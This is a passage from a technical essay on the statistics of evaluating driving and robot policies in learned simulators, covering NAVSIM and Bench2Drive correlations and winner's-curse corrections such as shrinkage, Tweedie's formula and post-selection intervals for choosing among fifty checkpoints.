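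Xiaomi's own results include counts this small. In a separate experiment, it ran three policies in 1,000 simulated scenes. Two existing policies collided in 14 and 12 scenes (1.4% and 1.2%), and a policy that Xiaomi had trained inside the simulator collided in 4 (0.4%). Two equally safe policies with 16 collisions between them would split them 12 to 4, or more unevenly, about 8% of the time (own arithmetic). The trained policy may also have learned to suit the simulator that tested it. The two existing policies can hardly be separated by collisions, which differ by only two, although the same scenes separate them clearly by completion rate, at 80.3% for one and 95.2% for the other.

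The simulator's errors also matter more when real collisions are rare. Suppose version A really collides in 2 of 1,000 scenes and version B in 4. If the simulator shows false collisions in another 5 scenes for A and 3 for B, both end up with 7. False collisions in a fraction of a percent of scenes are enough to hide that B collides twice as often, however many scenes the developer adds (own arithmetic). Missed collisions can also hide such a difference, and they make a version more likely to win because selection favours low counts.

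### Tests that start just before the danger

Developers can get more failures from the same number of runs by testing mainly difficult moments. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) ran a planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the path, in a learned simulator on 90 selected events and started each run 1.2 seconds before the event. Failures are common in such tests. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a benchmark with 28 kinds of difficult event, in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a planner with hand-written rules in 81%. At the learned policy's failure rate of 38%, a hundred scenes produce about 38 failures, enough to reveal large differences between versions.

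*Beyond the Benchmark* also checked whether the simulator itself causes failures. When the simulated car followed the human driver's recorded path, it completed all 90 events. Since the other road users also followed their recorded paths, this tests the scoring more than the images. The result is also compatible with a false-failure rate of up to 3.3% (own arithmetic), which is acceptable when a third of runs fail but far too high for counting collisions that occur in 0.2% of scenes. A second check compared the planner's output on real images and on the simulator's versions of them. Its decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of the images, and the end points of its four-second plans differed by a median of 0.15 metres. Both checks support using the simulator to find failures, but neither compares a ranking of policies with road results.

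Testing a version on a set of difficult scenes gives its failure rate per difficult scene. To estimate failures per kilometre, a developer also needs to know how often each kind of scene occurs on the road. If one version handles cyclists better and another handles merging traffic better, their ranking can depend on the mix of scenes.

Choosing scenes because an earlier version failed in them creates another bias. Suppose the old version has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt in each of 200 scenes. One pass produces about 20 failures. If the developer reruns the same version in those 20 scenes, it will fail in only two of them on average, so an unchanged policy appears to have fixed 90% of its failures (own arithmetic). Running the old version several times in each scene avoids this mistake. *X-World 1.6* (2026), a paper on another driving simulator, describes replaying the moments before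 a failure to see whether the simulated policy repeats it. It also reports that road testers noticed better driving after training in the simulator, but gives no figures from road tests.

Developers can also measure the distance to the nearest vehicle or how well the car stays in the centre of its lane. Every run provides values for such measures, so they are far less noisy than a collision count. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests of one policy, replayed two seconds of each recording and simulated the next eight. It found that such measures correlated highly between the road and the simulation. But because it tested only one policy, it cannot show whether the version that keeps the largest distances also has the fewest collisions.

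### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive: a good overall ranking with a weak collision part

Many driving benchmarks combine safety with other qualities in one score. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined whether such a score from one test predicts the result of another that takes more compute. They collected published results for eight driving methods on the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive benchmarks.

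Neither NAVSIM nor Bench2Drive is the kind of learned simulator discussed here. NAVSIM scores a single four-second plan against recorded traffic, which does not react to the car. Its second version adds more starting views, but according to *LaWanle* these are rendered in advance, so the views a policy receives never depend on its own plan. Bench2Drive runs a policy step by step on 220 routes, but it does so in CARLA, a conventional simulator that produces images with a game engine.

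NAVSIM combines five parts into one score:

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12.

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its own fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC the time left before a possible collision, C comfort, and EP progress along the route. Bench2Drive's Driving Score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the Driving Score and each NAVSIM measure except comfort, on which all eight methods scored at least 99.9.

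| NAVSIM measure | Range over the eight methods | Correlation with Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 83.4 to 93.5 | 0.90 |
| Progress | 78.7 to 91.3 | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 91.9 to 99.0 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 92.9 to 97.2 | 0.59 |
| No collisions | 97.8 to 99.5 | 0.45 |

A developer who picked the method with the best combined score would get a Driving Score of 83.0, about 6 points below the best of the eight. One who used the collision part of that score alone would choose SafeDrive, with a Driving Score of 66.8, about 22 points below the best (own arithmetic). The 6-point gap may be partly luck, since Wang and colleagues report that a method's Driving Score varies by about 5 points between runs.

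Wang and colleagues correlated NAVSIM's collision part with the whole Driving Score, which also depends on how much of the route the car completes, so the correlation of 0.45 does not mean that the collision part fails to predict collisions. The figure is also very uncertain because it comes from only eight methods, and without SafeDrive it would be 0.67 (own arithmetic).

SafeDrive has the best values for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but ranks only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overly cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises. This explanation is uncertain because the scores they compare come from a version of the rules that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's own controller steers towards a target point and overrules the policy, so the Driving Score partly reflects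 the benchmark's steering.

Collisions have little influence on NAVSIM's combined score because all eight methods are close to the maximum collision score. SafeDrive falls 0.5 points short of that maximum and UniAD, the weakest method, falls 2.2 points short, more than four times as much. This difference changes the combined score by only about 1.5 points, while the difference in progress between the slowest and fastest methods changes it by about 5 (own arithmetic). A version that drives faster and crashes more often can therefore rank first, and a developer will notice only by checking the collision count separately.

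## Correcting a sweep of fifty checkpoints: shrinkage and post-selection intervals

In the invented sweep of fifty checkpoints, the winner scores 80.7% on average but truly succeeds in only 66.1% of attempts. Statisticians have two main ways to correct this score. Shrinkage moves it towards the group average to estimate the true success rate. Post-selection intervals leave the score unchanged and put a range around it that accounts for the winner having been chosen from fifty checkpoints. Both can remove the effect of rollout noise, but neither can detect policy-specific error from the simulator scores alone.

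### Deriving the shrinkage factor

Suppose the true success rates of the candidates follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t, and each score adds an independent normal error with standard deviation e. Before the analyst sees a score, the density of a true rate x is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2t²). The density of a score s, given x, is proportional to exp(−(s − x)²/2e²). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the product is again a normal distribution in x. Its mean lies where the product peaks, which is where

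(s − x)/e² = (x − m)/t².

Solving for x gives the corrected score:

x = m + t²/(t² + e²) · (s − m).

The remaining variance is t²e²/(t² + e²).

In the sweep, m is 60%, t² is 25 and e² is 60, of which 36 comes from policy-specific error and 24 from rollout noise. The shrinkage factor is therefore 25/85, or 0.29. It shrinks the winner's lead over the average from 20.7 points to 6.1, which gives an estimate of 66.1%. The remaining standard deviation is 4.2 points, so the 95% range is 58% to 74% (own arithmetic).

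The assumption of a normal distribution matters most for the best candidates. If one checkpoint's true rate and score were both 85%, the formula would correct the score to 67.4%, almost 18 points too low (own arithmetic). *Valuing Winners* warns of this risk when one option is far better than the rest. Shrinkage also does not remove error shared by all checkpoints. If the simulator scores every checkpoint 10 points too high, the group average and every corrected score will also be 10 points too high.

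### Empirical Bayes, James-Stein and Tweedie's formula

A developer rarely knows m and t in advance, so empirical Bayes methods estimate them from the scores. The average of the fifty scores estimates m, and their variance estimates t² + e². If the developer knows e², subtracting it from the variance gives an estimate of t².

A related method came from a question about estimating several averages at once. Berger (2025) recounts in a lecture that Blyth (1951) and Stein (1959) proved that with one or two averages, no method always beats reporting each one as measured. With three or more, James and Stein found a method that does. If each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of one, their estimator multiplies the list x of p measurements by

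1 − (p − 2)/|x|²,

where |x|² is the sum of their squares. This lowers the total squared error on average, whatever the true values are.

The James-Stein estimator shrinks towards zero. A common variant for scores shrinks towards the group average s̄ instead, with the factor

1 − (K − 3)e²/Σ(sᵢ − s̄)².

In the normal model, this factor averages exactly t²/(t² + e²), or 25/85 in the sweep, but it varies between sweeps with a standard deviation of about 0.15, enough to move the winner's corrected score by about 3 points (own arithmetic). Hu and Tang saw similar scatter, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.21, when they estimated shrinkage factors from single runs with 16 test items. The James-Stein guarantee covers only the total error over all fifty checkpoints, so the winner's own error can still grow.

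A few very poor checkpoints can distort any correction that relies on the variance of the scores. Suppose two of the fifty collapsed during training and score 10%. The average falls to 58% and the variance rises from 85 to about 178. An analyst who correctly subtracts 60 then gets a shrinkage factor of 0.66 and corrects the winner's score to 73.0%, although the two failures carry no information about how good the top checkpoints are (own arithmetic).

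Tweedie's formula avoids this because it depends only on how common scores are near the one in question. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, credits Robbins with first reporting it in 1956 and studies it as a correction for the largest of many estimates. With f(s) for the density of all scores, the expected true rate behind a score s is

s + e² · d/ds ln f(s).

The density falls as s rises above the average, so its logarithm has a negative slope at high scores and the formula lowers them. If the scores are normal, the slope is −(s − m)/(t² + e²) and the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage. At 80.7%, the slope is −0.244 per point. Multiplying this slope by 60 gives a reduction of 14.6 points, to 66.1%. The two collapsed checkpoints have little effect on this result because they barely change the density near 80% (own arithmetic).

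The formula requires no assumption about how the true rates are distributed, but the analyst must estimate the slope and supply e², the size of the error. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes the formula's use in genetics, where researchers estimate the density from the effects of variants across the genome. A sweep has only fifty scores, with a handful near the winner's and none above it, so the estimated slope at the winner's score depends mostly on the curve the analyst chooses to fit.

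### Subtracting rollout noise alone

Rollout noise is easy to calculate from the success rate and the number of rollouts, but the scores don't show policy-specific error separately. An analyst who overlooks that error subtracts only the rollout variance of 24 from the score variance of 85 and treats the remaining 61 as real differences between checkpoints. The shrinkage factor is then 61/85, or 0.72, and the corrected score is 74.9%, still 8.8 points too high.

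Different ways of dividing those 61 units of variance predict identical simulator scores, so more careful statistics would not help. The table shows three of these divisions (my arithmetic).

| Standard deviation of true success rates | Standard deviation of policy-specific error | Correct estimate for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 points | 0 | 74.9% |
| 5 points | 6 points | 66.1% |
| 0 | 7.8 points | 60.0% |

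In the last row, all fifty checkpoints are equally good, so their ranking reflects only error. We cannot distinguish the three cases from simulated rollouts, however many we run.

Hu and Tang did not have this problem, because the choice of test items caused most of the difference between their scores and real accuracy. In a learned simulator, scene-by-scene results show only the rollout noise.

### When shrinkage changes the winner

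If every candidate has the same shrinkage factor and the same group average, shrinkage moves the scores closer together without changing their order. The developer therefore deploys the same checkpoint, and only the reported success rate changes.

Unequal numbers of rollouts can change the ranking. Suppose one checkpoint scores 82% in 25 rollouts and another scores 78% in 100. The first checkpoint's rollout noise has a variance of 96, so its shrinkage factor is only 25/157. Shrinkage lowers its score to 63.5% and the other's to 65.3%, so the checkpoint with the lower raw score becomes the better choice (own arithmetic).

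Shrinking scores towards group averages can also change their order. Suppose a developer compares two training runs whose checkpoints average 55% and 65%. The best checkpoint of the weaker run scores 78%, and the best of the stronger run scores 76%. If true rates within each run have a standard deviation of 5 points, shrinking each score towards its own run's average gives 61.8% and 68.2%. The 78% score probably owes more to luck, because it is much further above its run's average.

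This correction works only if the difference between the runs is real. If the simulator overrates every checkpoint of the stronger run by 10 points, the second checkpoint's true rate is 58.2% on average, and shrinkage has replaced the better checkpoint with the worse one (own arithmetic).

### Dawid's argument about selection

The formula for the corrected score does not include K, the number of checkpoints tested, so a checkpoint that scores 80.7% gets a corrected score of 66.1% whether it is the best of fifty or the only one tested. The statistician Philip Dawid explained in 1994 that a Bayesian estimate already takes all the data into account, so the analyst's reason for looking at one candidate adds no information about it. The estimate needs no further adjustment for selection if the prior, the assumed distribution of true rates, is correct.

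Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated this with a simulation. In each of 1,000 runs, he drew ten true values with a variance of 1 and measured each with an error variance of 4. He kept one measurement at random in half of the runs and the highest measurement in the other half. The slope of true values on measured values was about the same in both halves, at 0.19 for the random measurements and 0.20 for the highest ones. The shrinkage formula gives 0.20.

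Senn explains that an analyst who knows the prior already knows how good candidates are in general, so the other nine measurements add no information. The result changes if the group may be better or worse than usual. In a second simulation, each group of ten had its own average, drawn at random, and the two slopes no longer agreed.

A similar change to the sweep shows how the other scores affect the estimate. Suppose the averages of training runs vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, while checkpoints within a run still vary by 5. If the developer tests a single checkpoint and it scores 80.7%, the estimate is 74.0%, because the whole run may be good. If 49 other checkpoints from the run average 59.6%, as they typically would in the sweep, the estimate falls to 66.1%. If they average 70%, it is 73.2% (own arithmetic). The estimate depends on the average of the other scores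 but, as Senn points out, not on whether the checkpoint had the highest score.

Dawid advised choosing the prior carefully, because convenient priors can assume more knowledge than anyone has. The analyst who overlooks policy-specific error has, in effect, chosen a wrong prior. The resulting 95% range runs from 67% to 83% in an average sweep and contains the winner's true rate in only 44% of sweeps. The correct prior gives an equally wide range that contains the true rate in 95% of sweeps (own arithmetic).

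### Simultaneous intervals

Post-selection intervals don't require a prior. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of a score. The winner's score of 80.7% gives a standard error of √(0.807 × 0.193/100), or 3.9 points, so its interval runs from 73% to 88%. This interval would be fair for a checkpoint chosen in advance, but the winner's score is likely to include good luck.

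Simultaneous intervals are wide enough to contain all fifty long-run scores at once with 95% probability, including the winner's. The simplest version is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of candidates. With fifty candidates, each interval extends 3.29 standard errors on either side of the measured score. The winner's interval then runs from 68% to 94%, which still excludes the winners' average true rate of 66.1%.

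The luck that raises the winning score also makes its standard error too small, because success rates near 80% vary less than those near 60%. With the 4.9 points of noise in the model, the Bonferroni interval runs from 65% to 97% (own arithmetic), and it includes 66.1% because it is so wide. All such intervals estimate the winner's long-run simulator score, which averages 74.9% and includes its policy-specific error.

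*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) shortens simultaneous intervals by concentrating on the serious contenders. Its zoom correction tests possible sets of long-run scores against the observed ones. Each test allows large errors for candidates far below the best, since these are unlikely to win, so almost all of the 5% error probability goes to the close competitors. The winner's interval contains every score the winner has in at least one set that passes. This gives the full simultaneous interval if all candidates perform alike and nearly the ordinary interval if the winner is far ahead.

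The sweep is too noisy for this method to help. In the simpler version, the lower limit improves on Bonferroni only if some candidate scores more than four Bonferroni half-widths (64 points here) below the winner, but the lowest of the fifty checkpoints is typically only about 41 points below. The upper limit improves by less than a tenth of a point (own arithmetic).

Zrnic and Fithian also show how to list the candidates that could be the best. For this sweep, the simpler version of their method lists every checkpoint within two half-widths (32 points) of the top score, which is about 45 of the fifty (own arithmetic). With 95% confidence, the sweep therefore rules out only a few of the weakest checkpoints, even as candidates for the highest long-run simulator score.

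### Conditional and hybrid intervals

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, account for the selection directly. A winning checkpoint's score must exceed the runner-up's, so it follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score, provided the candidates' errors are independent. The conditional interval contains the long-run scores for which the observed score would be neither unusually high nor unusually low in that cut-off distribution. Its 95% coverage holds for each possible winner. For example, the interval contains checkpoint 37's long-run score in 95% of the sweeps in which checkpoint 37 finishes first.

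An interval with this guarantee can become extremely long when the leading checkpoints have similar scores. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that its expected length is infinite. Andrews and colleagues therefore also developed a hybrid interval. *Valuing Winners* describes a version in which the analyst first allocates a tenth of the 5% error rate to simultaneous intervals. The conditional calculation then uses the remainder and assumes that those intervals contain the true values, which limits the length of the hybrid interval.

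The table shows both methods applied to a winning score of 80.7% with 4.9 points of noise (own arithmetic). In an average sweep, the runner-up is 3.6 points behind.

| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Conditional interval | Hybrid interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Below 0% to 88% | 62% to 88% |
| 3.6 points | 55% to 90% | 62% to 90% |
| 10 points | 69% to 90% | 69% to 91% |

With a lead of one point, the conditional interval doesn't rule out any low success rate. With a lead of ten, both methods give intervals close to the ordinary one, which runs from 71% to 90% at this noise level. In an average sweep, the hybrid interval is 28 points wide, compared with 32 for Bonferroni and 35 for the conditional interval. The conditional and hybrid intervals both include 66.1%, but again only because they are wide, since neither measures the simulator's error.

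*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid method's 95% coverage holds on average over all possible winners, but no longer for each one separately. Zrnic and Fithian's *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) found in simulations that hybrid intervals vary less in length than conditional ones but still get longer as the number of candidates increases.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) reduces the conditional method to a simple rule. To test whether the best candidate beats a threshold, the analyst calculates a p-value for each candidate, the probability of scoring at least as high as it did if its long-run score were exactly at the threshold. The winner passes the conditional test at the 5% level if its p-value is less than 5% of the next smallest. With a threshold of 60%, the winner's p-value is about 0.000012 and the runner-up's about 0.00024. Their ratio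 is 4.8%, so the winner only just passes. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by fifty and gives 0.0006, far stronger evidence from the same scores (own arithmetic). According to the paper, the conditional method can do better than the simultaneous one only if some candidates are clearly below the threshold.

Most of these calculations assume normally distributed scores, but a rollout either succeeds or fails. *Valuing Winners* found that with yes-or-no outcomes and small samples, the hybrid interval contained the true value less often than its stated rate. The paper's own empirical-likelihood method contained it close to 95% of the time. This method first tests whether the leading candidates are practically tied, then uses the result to set how conservative the interval is.

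### Fresh rollouts of the winner

Rerunning the winner from fresh scenes makes these corrections unnecessary. An ordinary interval around the new score, which averages 74.9%, is valid for the winner's long-run simulator score, but not for its true success rate.

The table shows how often, over many sweeps, the 95% ranges contain the long-run simulator score and how often they contain the true success rate. It assumes 4.9 points of noise in a score from 100 rollouts (own arithmetic).

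| Method | Range in an average sweep | Contains the long-run simulator score | Contains the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 71% to 90% | 81% | 16% |
| Bonferroni interval | 65% to 97% | 99% | 61% |
| 100 fresh rollouts | 65% to 84% | 95% | 54% |
| 1,000 fresh rollouts | 72% to 78% | 95% | 12% |
| Shrinkage for rollout noise only | 67% to 83% | 95% | 44% |
| Shrinkage for both errors | 58% to 74% | 45% | 95% |

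With 1,000 fresh rollouts, the range is much narrower than with 100 but contains the true rate much less often, because it narrows around the checkpoint's rate in the simulator instead of the true one. A developer who reports "75%, plus or minus 3 points" after such a rerun has a precise estimate of only the simulator rate.

An analyst who knows the size of the policy-specific error can add it to the intervals. With a total error of 7.7 points, the Bonferroni interval extends from 55% to 100% (own arithmetic). It now allows for both kinds of error but is too wide to be very useful. Shrinkage gives a narrower range because it also uses the fact that true success rates far above the average are rare.

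### Estimating the simulator's error from eight checkpoints

To estimate the size of the policy-specific error, the developer needs checkpoints with both simulated and real results. For each checkpoint, the difference between the simulated and real rates contains shared error, policy-specific error, rollout noise and chance in the real trials. Shared error does not affect the variance of these differences. The developer can calculate the variances due to rollout noise and chance in the real trials, then subtract them from the variance of the differences to get the variance of the policy-specific error.

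With only eight checkpoints, this estimate is very uncertain. Even with unlimited rollouts and real trials, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from 0.66 to 2.04 times the estimate. The table shows the effect on the sweep if the eight differences vary exactly as much as expected (own arithmetic).

| Rollouts and real attempts per checkpoint | 95% interval for policy-specific error | Resulting estimate for the winner |
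|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated, 50 real | 0 to 19 points | 60% to 75% |
| 1,000 simulated, 200 real | 2.8 to 13.9 points | 60% to 73% |
| Unlimited | 4.0 to 12.2 points | 60% to 71% |

With 50 real attempts per checkpoint, the data are compatible both with a perfect simulator and with a sweep whose ranking is entirely due to error. Paired results for all fifty checkpoints, with unlimited trials, would narrow the interval to between 0.84 and 1.25 times the estimate, but the developer would have to test the whole sweep on real robots to get them.

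If the developer tests the eight highest scorers, their scores will exceed their real rates by almost 10 points on average, even in a simulator with no shared error (own arithmetic). An analyst could easily mistake this selection effect for shared error and expect the same gap at every other checkpoint.

Fitting a line to real success rates against simulated scores makes better use of the trials. In the normal model, the line's slope is the shrinkage factor, 25/85, and its height also corrects for shared error. With eight checkpoints chosen at random and 50 real attempts each, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of 0.39, larger than the slope itself. Testing the four highest and four lowest scorers instead reduces the standard deviation to about 0.17, because their scores are further apart (own arithmetic). This works only if the relation is a straight line over the whole range.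 An early checkpoint whose simulated score is wrong in a way the others' are not could tilt the line.

For a single sweep, it is better to run all the real trials on the winner. Testing the four highest and four lowest scorers takes 400 real attempts, or 16 human hours at the pace of the OpenVLA evaluation. The same number of attempts on the winner alone would measure its true rate with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The line fitted to the eight checkpoints would predict the true rate of a later sweep's winner with a typical error of about 6 points, as accurately as some 60 real attempts would. The line therefore saves real attempts only after about seven sweeps, and only if the simulator's errors stay the same size (own arithmetic).

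A wrong shrinkage factor can also distort an estimate that includes good real-world data. Suppose the winner succeeds in 31 of 50 real attempts, or 62%. Combining this with the correct estimate of 66.1%, each weighted by its precision, gives 65.0%. An analyst who allowed only for rollout noise would combine it with 74.9% and get 71.5%, because the wrong estimate gets more weight than the real attempts (own arithmetic).

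### When a correction is worth its variance

Removing bias can make an estimate less precise. *Valuing Winners* argues that the right correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. Besides overstatement and regret, the paper considers the gap between the winning score and the true rate of the best candidate. Overstatement equals this gap plus the regret. In the sweep, the gap is 9.5 points and the regret is 5.1, so the overstatement is 14.6.

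Bias and scatter both affect how accurately a developer can predict the winner's real performance, so the table combines them in the root-mean-square error (own arithmetic).

| Estimate of the winner's true success rate | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Winning score | 14.6 points | 15.5 points |
| 100 fresh rollouts | 8.8 points | 11.2 points |
| Shrinkage for rollout noise only | 8.8 points | 9.9 points |
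| 80 real attempts | 0 | 5.3 points |
| Shrinkage for both errors, with known sizes | 0 | 4.2 points |

Shrinkage for rollout noise has a smaller typical error than 100 fresh rollouts and requires no more rollouts. The fresh rollouts have the same bias and add their own noise, but using them requires no assumption about how the checkpoints' rates are distributed.

*Valuing Winners* compared corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and up to 100 participants. When the treatments were equally or almost equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias. This method involves choosing the winner on one half of the data, measuring it on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations of a single outcome, the uncorrected score was best, because the worse treatment rarely won and a correction mostly added scatter.

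At a rollout success rate near 60%, 0.8 standard deviations is a gap of 39 percentage points (own arithmetic). Neighbouring checkpoints differ by far less, so their scores usually need correcting. The scores need not be corrected when comparing a working policy with a failed training run.

In another simulation, modelled on a commercial platform for website tests, 82% of the variants had no effect. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error when there were few variants, but bootstrap corrections overtook it as the number rose towards ten. Bootstrap corrections draw new samples from the data, repeat the selection in each one and subtract the average overstatement. Like the other methods compared, they correct only for chance in the data.

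In the simulations in *Valuing Winners*, no correction led to better choices than the uncorrected scores. For two checkpoints whose long-run scores differ by 5 points, choosing on all 100 rollouts gives an average regret of 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 if half the rollouts are kept for a fair estimate (own arithmetic). A developer can therefore pick the winner on all the rollouts and correct its score afterwards.

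The paper also warns that a correction with too much scatter can make it impossible to tell whether a new option beats the existing one. In the sweep, the corrected estimate is precise enough for some decisions. If the current policy succeeds 60% of the time, the average winner has a 93% chance of being better. If the developer has promised a customer 80% success, the winner has about a one in 2,000 chance of meeting that promise. The analyst who corrected only for rollout noise would put that chance at 11% (own arithmetic).
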